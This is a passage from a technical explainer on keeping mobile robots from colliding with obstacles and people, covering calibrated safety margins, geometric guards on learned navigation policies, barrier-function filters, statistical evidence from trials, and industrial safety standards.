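The worst-case margin clearly prevented collisions. Three collisions in 15 runs (20%) is above the permitted 15%, but a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would have three or more about 40% of the time. More seriously, the real rooms contained four to eight chairs, while the simulated ones had one to five. The guarantee strictly covers only rooms like the simulated ones, so these runs test how well the margin works outside the conditions the guarantee covers.

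The 85% applies to rooms, not to hours of driving or metres travelled. If a robot works in one room all year, the whole year counts as one trial, like a single room among the 400. If that room is among the 15% that the margin doesn't cover, the robot may be at risk of hitting the same chair every day. The guarantee also requires fixed obstacles, a known robot position, and a planner that never leaves the space marked as free.

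The percentage also doesn't apply to each kind of room separately. Suppose a margin covers 95% of ordinary rooms but only 20% of rooms with glass walls. If one calibration room in ten has glass walls, overall coverage is 87.5%, well above the target. In a new office building where half the rooms have glass walls, coverage is 57.5%. The original calculation was correct, but its guarantee doesn't hold for a different mix of rooms, and nothing in the method alerts the robot that the mix has changed.

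Several successors make the margin depend on conditions. *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) calibrates the free space around a vehicle in smoke or fog, where a single margin would be too small in thick fog and needlessly large in clear air. It compares the share of laser beams that return from each direction with the share expected from the map, sorts the result into four classes, and uses a separate margin for each. On held-out recordings, coverage in each class stayed close to the 90% target.

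This guarantee applies to a randomly drawn map cell that is too close to a wall, not to a whole room or flight. Kim and Kim point out that it doesn't automatically extend to the cell the vehicle enters, because the planner chooses that cell using the same map whose errors the margin is supposed to cover. This is another example of the optimiser's curse. To limit the total risk over a flight by adding up the risks at each moment, they would have to divide the permitted error among all the moments. A 10% limit over 100 moments would allow an error rate of only 0.1% at each.

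*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) also replaces the single margin, here with one that a network adapts to the situation. Its simulated tests include a LiDAR that misses 18.8% of glass, views in which 57.5% of obstacles are hidden, and a position error with a standard deviation of half a metre. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2026) uses conformal prediction to correct the hazardous areas a network marks, before a learned policy acts on them.

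A margin can also change while the robot drives. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a planner that adjusts its safety bounds this way around moving obstacles. Usually, the software widens the margin a lot after each prediction error larger than the margin and narrows it a little after each success. For a target failure rate of 10%, the widening step might be nine times the narrowing step, so the two balance when one prediction in ten fails. This works even when conditions change, but it controls only the average failure rate over a long period, so failures can still cluster just after the robot enters a new place.

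A high success rate doesn't by itself show that a probabilistic guarantee holds. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated obstacle margins on 5,000 samples to cover the sensing error 95% of the time, and its simulated robot succeeded in 96.1% of runs. But a run can succeed even when a margin fails to cover the error, if the error lies away from the robot's path.

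### Probabilities from geometry

The probability of a collision is easier to check when it follows from a known uncertainty. *Safe and Efficient Path Planning under Uncertainty via Deep Collision Probability Fields* (Herrmann, Zach and colleagues, 2024) considers an obstacle whose position the robot knows only roughly. If the position error follows a bell curve, the chance that the robot and the obstacle overlap has one correct value, but no simple formula gives it, even when both are rectangles. A program can estimate it by placing the obstacle at random many times and counting the overlaps, but this is too slow for a moving robot.

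Herrmann and colleagues therefore counted collisions beforehand, with up to four million placements per example, and trained a network, called a deep collision probability field, to predict the collision probability. Each training label is a probability, so they could compare the network's predictions with the correct values. They report that it is reasonably accurate down to probabilities of about 0.001. For extra caution, they train several networks and use the highest prediction, or the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around the average.

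Even an accurate network will predict the wrong probability if the assumed uncertainty is wrong. Suppose a robot passes 20 cm from the estimated edge of an obstacle. If the position error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the chance that the obstacle reaches into the robot's path is about 2%. If the standard deviation is really 20 cm, the chance is about 16%. The network can't correct for this because it takes the uncertainty as an input. The planner also limits the risk at each step rather than over the whole path. Fifty steps at 1% each give a total risk of about 39% if the steps are independent, but only 1% if the same error determines the outcome of every step.

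Occupancy grids have a similar weakness because their update rule adds up the evidence from successive readings as if the errors were independent. A robot that stands still in front of a clean glass door repeats the same error with every scan. With the values that Hornung and colleagues use for hits and misses, 30 scans that pass through the glass, which take three seconds at ten scans a second, would reduce the probability of an obstacle there to about 1 in 190,000.

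Hornung and colleagues don't let a cell's occupancy probability fall below about 12%. That number isn't calibrated either. If a robot's path crossed 20 cells that had been empty for hours, and the software treated their 12% risks as independent, it would calculate a 92% chance of hitting something. Geometric planners usually avoid this problem because they only check whether each cell's probability is above or below a threshold.

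## Does a geometric guard make a learned planner safe?

A geometric guard makes a learned planner safer, but it can't prevent collisions with obstacles that its sensor misses or doesn't cover. In corridor trials with three small robots, one guard prevented between half and all of the collisions that two learned policies would otherwise have caused.

### Ways of combining the methods

Besides adding a geometric guard, designers can combine learning with geometry by using a network to build the map or predict the robot's motion, and a geometric method to check for collisions.

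| Combination | What the network supplies | What the geometric part does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard** | A path or command | Rejects or bends it if an obstacle is too close | The guard's sensor misses the obstacle |
| **Learned map** | Distances or occupied space | Tests candidate paths against the map | The map is wrong |
| **Learned motion model** | The future positions of the robot's body | Tests those positions against a measured map | The map is wrong, or the robot moves differently |
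| **Formal safety filter** | A command, and sometimes the safety function | Changes the command just enough to meet a mathematical safety condition | The condition doesn't fit the robot or its surroundings |

A guard or filter is the easiest option to add to an existing robot. Derajić points out that the same filter can supervise a classical planner, a learned policy or a human operator without changing any of them.

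### A guard on the policy's own camera

CARE, the guard that Kim and colleagues built for policies such as NoMaD and ViNT, needs no extra sensor. A second network estimates distances from the policy's camera image, and the software marks obstacles within 1.0 to 1.2 m on a top-down map. Each obstacle pushes the planned path away with an imaginary force that falls with the cube of the distance, so an obstacle 25 cm from the path pushes eight times as hard as one at 50 cm. CARE then rotates the whole path by up to 45 degrees. If the new path points more than 30 degrees to one side, the robot turns on the spot before driving on, because a sharp turn at speed could bring it close to obstacles that have only just come into its camera's view.

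Kim and colleagues first tested the policies in a known corridor without added obstacles, where NoMaD and ViNT each succeeded in 10 of 10 runs. For the main tests, they added plastic boxes that were not in the policies' training data. NoMaD explored a 3.5 by 2.8 m area with ten boxes, 20 times on each robot with and without CARE. Both policies also drove to a goal along a 24 m corridor, through ten different arrangements of boxes. Each entry in the table gives the result without CARE and then with it.

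| Robot and camera view | NoMaD's average distance before a collision | Collisions per corridor run, NoMaD | Collisions per corridor run, ViNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LoCoBot, 170°** | 2.0 m → 21.7 m | 0.7 → 0 | 0.4 → 0 |
| **TurtleBot4, 89.5°** | 1.4 m → 4.6 m | 0.7 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| **RoboMaster, 120°** | 2.9 m → 8.5 m | 0.8 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 0.2 |

LoCoBot had no collisions in its 20 guarded corridor runs but still hit boxes with the same guard in the smaller, denser area, so a collision-free record in one layout is weak evidence of safety in a more crowded one. Its true average distance in the denser area may be somewhat above 21.7 m, because Kim and colleagues ended a run once the robot had driven 30 m.

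The collisions on the other two robots had several causes. The depth network sometimes misjudged distances to surfaces without a pattern, or in difficult light. TurtleBot4's camera had a narrow view, so it missed obstacles at the robot's sides and had particular trouble when the robot drove straight at a wall. RoboMaster's camera is at the front, so in a turn it passed an obstacle before the rest of the body did, and the robot's side could hit something no longer in the image.

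CARE is also limited to adjusting the path it receives. On TurtleBot4, it raised the share of corridor runs that reached the goal from 20% to 50% with NoMaD and from 70% to 100% with ViNT. Kim and colleagues warn that if the policy heads directly at an obstacle, even a strong push may not be enough. The guarded runs took up to 24% longer.

In tests with people, a person stepped in from the side, overtook the robot and stopped in front of it, or walked up to it and stopped. The policies collided in 7 to 10 of every 10 runs without the guard and in none of 60 runs with it. This is strong evidence that the guard helps, although a robot with a true collision rate of 5% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 60 such runs without a collision. All these runs used LoCoBot, which has the widest camera view, at no more than 0.2 m/s. At that speed, with the delay and braking assumed earlier,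 it stops within about 5 cm.

Two other systems combine a learned path with geometry in a similar way. *SaferPath* (Zhang, Jiang and Chen, 2026) uses estimated depth to map where the robot can drive, then stretches or shrinks the policy's path until a strip as wide as the robot fits into the free area. If no such path exists, the robot stops and turns towards the larger open space. In a narrow simulated corridor, GNM, ViNT and NoMaD each failed in all 50 runs and had more than four collisions per run. With SaferPath, they succeeded in 54% to 80% of runs and had 0.16 to 0.52 collisions per run.

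Much of that safety came from the emergency stop. Zhang and colleagues removed it from the version with ViNT, so the robot followed the policy's original path whenever the guard found no safe one. Collisions rose from 0.16 to 1.14 per run.

*SemGeoNav* uses measured depth instead of distances estimated from a colour image. Its guard also estimates the time to contact, which is the distance ahead divided by how fast that distance is shrinking. If the distance falls from 1.04 m to 1.00 m in a tenth of a second, the robot is approaching at 0.4 m/s and has 2.5 seconds left. With several obstacles in the way, a four-legged robot succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with SemGeoNav, 4 with ViNT and none with NoMaD. ViNT with further training on the same robot succeeded in 5, so some of the advantage over the original ViNT could come from training or chance.

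SemGeoNav's success rate fell to 4 in 10 when imaginary repulsive forces replaced its geometric module. CARE also uses such forces, and the same kind sometimes stopped Borenstein and Koren's early robot from going through doorways.

### Collisions that a simulator hides

A learned policy can complete a simulated run while scraping against furniture. *Successful but Unsafe* measured how often this happens with six policies on its VLN-SAFE benchmark. A run counts as a success if the robot stops within 3 m of its goal, even if it touched something on the way. Depending on the policy, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included contact. OmniNav, the policy with the highest success rate, also had the highest share of successes with contact.

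The simulator's usual "sliding" setting hides the effect of this contact. If a command would take the robot into a wall, the simulator moves it along the wall instead. For example, a robot touching a wall that attempts a 25 cm step at 30 degrees to it slides about 22 cm along the surface without friction or damage. Software that detects collisions by checking whether the robot has stopped will miss most of them. In these tests, that method classified 78% to 88% of runs with contact as contact-free.

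With the alternative "blocking" setting, the simulator cancels the step and the robot stays where it is. The policies' success rates then fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, with OmniNav's falling from 67.5% to 31.4%. Blocking is not a realistic model of an impact either, but it stops a policy from making progress by pushing against a wall.

The guard in VLN-SAFE uses depth images from all around the robot and needs no training. It rejects a forward step that would bring the robot within 5 cm of a measured obstacle or repeat a step that already got it stuck. The software then turns the robot to the nearest clear direction, lets it take one step, and returns control to the policy.

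The guard relies on these measurements because the policies' own scores predict collisions poorly. Depth had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The record of earlier blocked steps reached 0.86 to 0.98, but it can't predict the first contact in a new place.

With blocking on, the guard cut the number of steps that caused contact by 62% to 98% and raised success rates by 7 to 29 percentage points. The drop in contact steps overstates the improvement in safety, because a robot that presses against one wall for 50 steps adds 50 to the count although it has hit the wall only once. The table therefore also gives the number of separate contacts, without the guard and then with it.

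| Policy | Collision steps per run | Separate contacts per run | Successful runs with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ETP-R1** | 18.1 → 3.2 | 2.6 → 2.7 | 42% → 32% |
| **ETPNav** | 21.1 → 3.0 | 2.2 → 2.5 | 32% → 27% |
| **OmniNav** | 18.7 → 7.1 | 3.4 → 6.3 | 48% → 56% |
| **StreamVLN** | 201.5 → 6.8 | 46.8 → 6.3 | 18% → 41% |
| **CMA** | 299.8 → 6.3 | 3.6 → 5.8 | 23% → 49% |

With the guard on, only StreamVLN made clearly fewer separate contacts. For the other four policies, the number stayed about the same or rose, partly because the guard split long contacts into several short ones. Between half and three quarters of the remaining contacts came within 12 steps of another, which suggests that the robot often returned to the same obstacle after the guard had turned it away.

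The share of successes with contact rose for three policies because the guard freed robots that would otherwise have ended the run stuck against a wall. Those runs now count as successes, but they still include the first contact. The number of successes without any contact also rose for all five policies.

Better measurements would remove most of the remaining contact. With the same rules for stopping and turning, 61.3% of all ETP-R1 runs succeeded without contact when the guard used the simulator's exact map, compared with 39.2% when it used depth images. *Successful but Unsafe* describes the guard as a heuristic without a formal guarantee. The paper's tests included no moving people and no physical robot.

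### Learned maps and learned motion

A geometric check can directly use distances estimated by a network, but it then treats errors in the estimates as real obstacles or real free space. *MonoMPC* compared two ways of using such estimates on a wheeled robot that had to drive past cardboard boxes with only an ordinary camera. A standard geometric planner, the dynamic window approach, built its map from estimated depth. The paper's own method fed the same kind of estimates into a learned collision predictor. Each method had 60 runs.

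| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| **MonoMPC** | 6.6% | 0% |
| **Geometric planner, up to 0.5 m/s** | 25% | 51.6% |
| **Geometric planner, up to 1 m/s** | 48.3% | 48.3% |

At the higher speed, the geometric planner completed only 2 of its 60 runs. The estimated positions of the boxes were often far off, and the error changed as the robot moved, so a fixed safety distance could not correct it. In some runs, false obstacles covered the goal. CARE avoids part of this problem by ignoring everything beyond about a metre. Kim and colleagues tuned this limit to prevent false alarms from distant walls and misread patches of floor.

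In a separate trial, MonoMPC collided in 8.3% of runs and NoMaD in 81.6%. The task should have suited NoMaD, since the goal was straight ahead and in view. The researchers had also fine-tuned NoMaD on recordings from similar scenes, so unfamiliar surroundings can't fully explain its failures. It usually steered away from the boxes, but not far enough. MonoMPC replaces NoMaD entirely rather than guarding it, so the trial supports predicting clearance for each path but doesn't measure what a guard would have added. MonoMPC also drove more slowly, averaging 0.28 m/s against NoMaD's 0.46 m/s.

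A network can also fill in parts of a map that no sensor has measured, such as the hidden half of a table or the wall behind a cupboard. In *Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied such a map in simulation. The robot used it both to choose where to look next and to check paths for collisions. A falsely predicted surface can send the robot to a useless viewpoint or make a free route appear blocked. Their software removes a predicted surface once two camera views have covered its position without measuring anything nearby.

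They warn that removing a predicted surface from the collision check needs stronger evidence than removing it from the list of places to explore, because the robot may then plan a path into a real obstacle. Two camera views that cover a position don't prove it is empty, since something in front may have hidden it. They suggest keeping the surface in the collision check until a measurement has passed through that position or several views have confirmed it is free. Their tests measured how much of each scene the robot mapped, not how often it collided.

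A planner can instead keep the map geometric and learn only how the robot moves. In *Learning Neural Observer-Predictor Models for Limb-level Sampling-based Locomotion Planning*, Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang (2025) trained a network on 50 minutes of a four-legged robot's movements, 10 of them on the real robot. For each of 1,000 candidate action sequences, the network predicts the position of the body and every leg joint over the next four seconds. The software represents the predicted body as 780 points and counts how many fall inside occupied cells of a LiDAR map.

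In a narrow passage, this planner failed in 15% of 20 runs. A simpler planner, which assumed that the robot would follow commands perfectly and that its legs would stay still, failed in 40%. The difference is five runs, which could be chance. The simpler planner's failures were often severe collisions, while the learned model's were typically minor scrapes.

The network's training data contained no obstacles, so engineers don't need to retrain it when the robot meets a new kind of obstacle. Kulkarni and colleagues say that networks that predict collision probabilities, by contrast, often depend on the mix of obstacles in their training data. The planner still depends on an accurate map and position estimate, and the team tested it only on flat ground.

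### Barrier functions and reachability

A formal safety filter replaces a guard's rules of thumb with a condition that, under stated assumptions, keeps the robot safe indefinitely. The most widely used kind relies on a control barrier function, h, which assigns a number to every state of the robot, including its speed and heading. Safe states have a positive h, and h is zero at the limit of safety. The filter accepts a command only if

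rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When h is large, the condition lets it fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so h can't become negative.

Suppose h is the distance to a wall minus a margin of 0.4 m. A robot driving straight at the wall reduces h at its own speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ × h. With γ = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when h is 2 m and up to 0.1 m/s when h is 0.1 m. If the policy commands 1.5 m/s when h is 1 m, the filter reduces the speed to 1 m/s.

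Real commands combine speed and steering, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |new command − policy's command|², subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the motors

A command that already meets the condition passes through unchanged. With several obstacles, the filter adds one barrier condition for each.

The wall example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. With γ = 2, the filter would allow 2 m/s when h is 1 m, but a robot that brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 1.33 m to stop. For this robot, the designer can subtract the braking distance from h as well:

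h = distance to the wall − margin − v² / (2 × braking deceleration)

Under full braking, the distance to the obstacle and the braking distance now shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the robot always has at least one acceptable command.

Derajić lists three premises behind the filter's guarantee. The robot must be able to meet the condition within its motor limits, the optimisation problem must always have a solution, and states in which the robot has hit something must not count as safe. The second premise can fail if, for example, two people approach from opposite sides, and the filter would then return no command. In practice, designers let the filter break the condition at a penalty so that the robot still receives a command, but the guarantee applies only while the condition is met.

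It is hard to write down a suitable h for a complicated robot among irregular obstacles. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates one by working backwards from collisions:

safety value now = the smaller of the clearance now and the best safety value the robot can reach next

The safety value is the smallest clearance the robot would have if it took the best evasive action from now on. A robot moving at 2 m/s toward a wall 1 m away still has positive clearance, but its safety value is negative because it can no longer stop in time. A reachability filter leaves the policy in control while the safety value is well above zero, and switches to the best evasive action as the value nears zero.

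The exact calculation is too slow for a moving robot. If each variable in the robot's state has 100 possible values, five variables give 10 billion states and six give a trillion. According to Derajić, the practical limit is about five or six variables, and even small problems take seconds to minutes. Each solution also holds for only one arrangement of obstacles.

Derajić therefore trains networks on solutions calculated in advance, which brings back the problem of prediction errors. A small error near the limit can give an unsafe state a positive value. To reduce the effect of such errors, some of the networks predict only a correction, which the software subtracts from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The correction can't be negative, so even a badly wrong network can't make the inside of a mapped obstacle count as safe. The network can still underestimate how much room the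 robot needs to stop, and it can't correct for an obstacle missing from the map. In the dissertation's simulations and robot trials, the learned safety functions avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed alternatives, especially around moving obstacles.

Other filters learn the whole correction from images. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a barrier filter that had exact positions from a simulator (*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*). The network receives three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the policy's command, and outputs a corrected command. Yoo and colleagues report fewer collisions in real places with moving people. However, the robot doesn't check the barrier condition while it drives, so the original filter's mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to the network. That filter also ignored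 anyone who did not appear in the three images, because the network could not have learned to react to them.

### Shared blind spots and separate sensors

A guard that uses the same camera as the policy can correct the policy's mistakes about an image, but it can't supply information the image lacks. CARE prevented collisions with unfamiliar boxes because its depth network could judge distances to objects that the policy had not learned to avoid. In darkness or in front of clean glass, both networks may fail. Kim and colleagues warn that CARE can miss reflective or transparent obstacles entirely.

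The guard's average miss rate can therefore be misleading. The collision rate depends on how often the guard misses the obstacles that the policy steers towards. Suppose a policy steers towards 1 obstacle in 100, and its guard misses 1 obstacle in 20. If the errors were independent, the robot would hit 1 obstacle in 2,000. But if the policy's errors mostly involve glass and dark objects, and the guard misses half of those, the robot will hit about 1 in 200.

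A guard also has to detect an obstacle while the robot still has room to stop. CARE's range of about 1 m was ample at 0.2 m/s, but the same guard on a faster robot might react too late. With the same delay and braking as before, a robot that detects a person 1 m away, walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, must be driving slower than about 0.55 m/s to stop before they meet. The guard can't protect a person who approaches from outside the camera's view, however slowly the robot drives.

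A guard with many false alarms can trap the robot by stopping it repeatedly. The VLN-SAFE guard therefore lets a step through after three depth warnings in a row, and ignores further depth warnings after twelve in one run. Steps let through by these rules caused at most 3% of the remaining collision steps in simulation. On a heavy robot near people, however, a designer might prefer to leave the robot stuck until someone helps.

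Several of these guards escape by turning on the spot, which can itself cause a collision. The robot in VLN-SAFE was a cylinder, so it could not hit anything by turning. But when a rectangular robot 0.8 m long and 0.5 m wide turns, its corners reach 47 cm from its centre, while its sides are only 25 cm away. It can drive straight past a box 30 cm to the side of its centre and still hit that box when it turns. A forward-facing camera may not cover the box.

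A guard with its own range sensor removes some of these weaknesses. A LiDAR works in the dark, can cover the robot's sides and back, and doesn't depend on a network's estimate of distance. But it may miss a glass door that the camera also misses, so adding it makes shared failures less likely but still possible. A software crash in the planner won't necessarily disable the guard if the guard also runs on its own computer and can apply the brakes directly, as certified safety scanners on industrial vehicles do.

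Combining sensors also helped in trials with a humanoid robot. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) compared learned reachability filters that used a camera, a LiDAR or both. The filters that used both had the fewest collisions and kept the greatest distance from obstacles. But these filters combined both sensors' data in one learned system, so an error in that system could cancel the benefit of either sensor. The obstacle was a blue bin, which a camera and a LiDAR can both detect easily, so the trials don't show how well one sensor compensates when the other fails.

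## What evidence would show that a robot is safe enough near people?

Trial runs alone can't show that a robot is safe near people, because serious collisions have to be so rare that no practical number of runs would reveal them. Makers of industrial robots therefore add a simple, separate function that stops the robot when something enters its path. Assessors examine that function's design and test whether it detects a person.

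### What a run of successes proves

If a robot completes n runs without a collision, its true collision rate per run could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper limit because a robot with exactly that rate would have a 5% chance of completing all n runs without a collision. The table gives the limit for some of the collision-free trials described earlier.

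| Trial | Runs without a collision | Upper limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| **TOPGN in low light** | 10 | 26% |
| **ORACLE among familiar obstacles** | 20 | 14% |
| **BADGR in an urban area** | 25 | 11% |
| **CARE with people** | 60 | 5% |

For larger numbers of runs, the limit is close to 3/n, so it takes about 300 collision-free runs to show a rate below 1%.

Near people, the rate per hour matters more than the rate per run. If each of CARE's 60 runs had lasted one minute, the trial would have covered an hour, and the upper limit on the collision rate would be about three per hour. To show fewer than one serious collision per million hours, a manufacturer needs about three million hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 20 hours a day would take 150 days to accumulate those hours. If one serious collision happens during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7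 million hours, or 237 days.

Even one serious collision per million hours may be too many. At that rate, the same fleet would have one every 50 days on average. To show that its rate is ten times lower, the fleet would have to run for more than four years without a serious collision.

The hours count only if the software stays the same, because an update can introduce new errors. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) report on three service robots they evaluated in German public places between 2023 and 2025. The developers kept changing the robots during the project, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically record the software versions. In the final underpass test, a sweeping robot avoided all the people, bags and bins in its way during one nine-minute run. That run alone is consistent with a rate of up to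 20 collisions per hour.

The hours also have to come from places similar to where the robot will work. Three million hours in warehouses with trained staff would provide little evidence about safety in a hospital corridor with visitors, children and glass doors.

### Simulation, near misses and hard tests

Simulation can produce the hours quickly. If 1,000 simulated robots run day and night at ten times real speed, they cover three million hours in less than two weeks. But they can only have the kinds of collision that the simulator models. The NoMaD policy trained in simulated homes, for example, had about six times as many collisions per kilometre on a real robot as in simulation. A collision in simulation is therefore more informative than a run without one. Engineers can repeat and study the failure, then test each new version of the software in the same scene.

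Near misses are more common than collisions, so a manufacturer can measure their rate sooner. Suppose earlier records show 1,000 near misses for each collision, and a fleet of 1,000 robots has 50 near misses in 100,000 hours of operation, which takes five days. The estimated rate is then one collision in two million hours. This estimate depends on the ratio of near misses to collisions, which a software update can change. A robot may also fail to record the most important near misses, because it can't record passing close to a person its sensors didn't detect. Measuring those requires separate cameras or sensors.

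Deliberately hard tests save time by concentrating on rare situations. Suppose a robot meets a person crouching in its path once in 1,000 hours. If it passes all 299 staged tests of this situation, we can be 95% confident that it hits at most 1% of crouching people, or at most one in 100,000 hours. Showing the same through ordinary driving would take about 300,000 hours without such a collision.

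The calculation requires a good estimate of how often the situation occurs, and the tests have to vary as much as real encounters do. Repeating one test 299 times with the same dummy in the same pose and light would show little more than repeating it a handful of times. Staged tests also leave out hazards that nobody thought of, such as the crane that the two Amazon drones hit.

### A simple function that stops the robot

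Safety engineers first try to remove the danger itself. According to Jacobs, in *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, a set of slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, designers may rely on protective devices only where a safer design isn't enough, and on warnings only for the risk that remains. A robot weighing 30 kg and moving at 0.3 m/s has about 1.4 joules of kinetic energy. One weighing 300 kg and moving at 2 m/s has 600 joules, over 400 times as much. For the light robot, force measurements may show that an impact is harmless, in which case a missed collision matters much less. (A slow robot can still crush someone against a wall if its motors are strong enough.)

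A heavy or fast robot has to stop before contact, and many industrial vehicles use a safety laser scanner for this. *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), an article by the scanner manufacturer SICK, describes how an engineer defines a protective field, an area around the vehicle that must stay clear. By default, if the scanner detects something in this field on two sweeps in a row, it switches off its safety outputs and the vehicle stops. An object in a larger warning field can make the vehicle slow down beforehand. The vehicle can also select a longer field as its speed rises.

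This is a geometric guard in a very simple form. It needs no map, and it stops the vehicle whatever the main planner commands.

The protective field must be at least as long as the stopping distance plus allowances for measurement errors. For the earlier robot at 2 m/s, that means more than 1.73 m. Dust or welding sparks can trigger false stops, which engineers can reduce by requiring more than two detections in a row. If each sweep takes 40 milliseconds, requiring five detections instead of two adds 0.12 seconds, so the field must be 24 cm longer. SICK points out that longer fields make stops more frequent and keep vehicles out of tight spaces.

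A certified scanner can still have a detection zone of the wrong size. The research institute of DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, began a study of scanners on mobile machines because users sometimes made this mistake. The institute also warns that users must add the manufacturer's allowance for measurement error when they set the zone's size.

A flat scanner misses anything above or below its plane, so some devices monitor a three-dimensional zone instead. The current scanner standard from the IEC (2025), the international body for electrical standards, also covers these devices. A separate 2025 standard specifies where to place protective devices relative to a danger, but according to DGUV it gives no details on positioning 3D zones.

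The robot must also be able to stop safely. A wheeled robot can brake and stand still, but a humanoid or a flying drone may fall on someone if its motors lose power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that researchers studying falls in legged robots aim to keep the robot upright or limit the damage, rather than to certify a protective stop.

### What performance level d means

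The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. To find the level a robot needs, an engineer considers how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. Level d covers dangerous failure rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure every one to ten million hours. According to SICK, a safety function that uses a safety laser scanner can reach level d at most.

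A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the robot from stopping when it should, for example if a relay sticks in the "on" position. Manufacturers estimate the rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of the parts, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and the arrangement of the circuits, so they don't have to run thousands of robots for years.

Suppose one channel, the chain from sensor to brake, fails dangerously once in ten years of continuous running. Its failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, too high for level d. Now suppose the robot has two such channels, either of which can stop it, and a daily check finds any fault. If the failures are independent, both channels will be out of action at once only about 3 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. But if one failure in 50 disables both channels together, such shared failures occur about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, more than 70 times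 as often. The total falls within the range for level d, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes. (The rate alone isn't enough to earn the level, because the standard also sets conditions for the design and the software.)

Relays wear out, but a programming error is present from the start and has the same effect whenever the same conditions return. Assessors therefore look at how the developers specified, wrote and tested the program. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe the usual assessment as a review of the design documents or source code, followed by practical tests. This suits a short program that compares distances with a fixed boundary, but a reviewer can read all of a neural network's code without learning which images it will get wrong.

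Level d describes the rate of dangerous failures, not the rate of collisions. A dangerous failure harms someone only if a person is in the way before anyone notices the fault, so collisions from this cause are rarer than the failures. But the rate leaves out cases where every part works and the sensor still doesn't detect the person, or the person steps in too late for the robot to stop.

Those cases can be far more common. Suppose a person enters the robot's path once an hour, and a fault-free sensor misses one person in 1,000. The robot then misses someone every 1,000 hours on average, although its electronics may fail dangerously only once in a million hours. Jacobs describes an old draft of the standard for personal care robots that acknowledged this difference. It set level e for collision avoidance on larger robots that carry passengers, but noted that the sensing might not reach that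 level. It required designers to reduce the sensors' systematic limits as far as reasonably practicable.

Newer work addresses detection separately. BSI's *Safety related sensors used for the protection of persons* covers how reliably a sensor detects people and defines tests for indoor and outdoor conditions that affect detection.

### What the standards require for detecting people

Three groups of standards are most relevant to mobile robots.

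| Standard | Where it applies | Detecting people | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 3691-4** | Driverless trucks, including many warehouse robots | Detection and brake control must reach level d | Does not cover the extra dangers of public areas |
| **ANSI/A3 R15.08** | Industrial mobile robots in the US | Risk assessment sets the required performance | Assumes that people have had training |
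| **ISO 13482** | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Required performance depends on the risk | New edition was still a draft in June 2026 |

Under ISO 3691-4, an automated truck must stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, so an assessor must test the sensor and the brakes together. The older European standard required only that detecting a person produce a signal that allowed the brakes to stop the truck, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). The brakes must also stop the truck within the range of the person detection, according to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the American National Standards Institute's overview of the current edition.

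The test covers only stationary people. TÜV Rheinland notes that the 2020 edition does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. The robot in the example could pass the test and still hit, at about 1.9 m/s, someone who steps out 0.5 m in front of it.

The permitted speed also depends on the space around the truck. With more than 50 cm of clearance on both sides and ahead, the truck may travel at its rated speed if person detection is active, but at no more than 0.3 m/s if detection is switched off. The final draft of ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023) does not cover the additional dangers from trucks that operate in public areas and refers readers to ISO 13482.

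R15.08 leaves more to the designer's judgement. *Introduction to Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* (Pratt, 2022), a talk by the interim chair of the R15.08 committee, describes Part 1 as focused on risk assessment and not prescriptive about performance levels. As in the truck standard, designers may suspend the detection of people at low speed, here below 0.3 m/s. The draft of Part 2 that Pratt presented required safety tests with stand-ins for adults standing, sitting, kneeling or lying down. It also required installers to document limits on later changes to the building, such as adding mirrors or glass doors.

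The series is now complete. According to a September 2026 overview by ANSI, Part 1, for manufacturers, was reaffirmed in 2026 without technical changes, and Part 2, for installers, was published in 2023. The trade association A3 (2026) published Part 3 on 23 April. It covers the duties of the company that uses the robots, including managing changes to the robots or their surroundings.

The main candidate standard for robots among the public is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed its replacement as a final draft in the approval phase. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has separate clauses on collisions, autonomous decisions, navigation and the sensing of objects. That draft bases the required performance on the severity of the harm, its probability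 and the chance of avoiding it.

Memmesheimer and colleagues, who include experts in occupational safety and product certification, found that most existing tests assume healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace. In a park, a robot may meet a toddler or a person who can't move away. It can also cause harm indirectly, for example by knocking over a charcoal grill.

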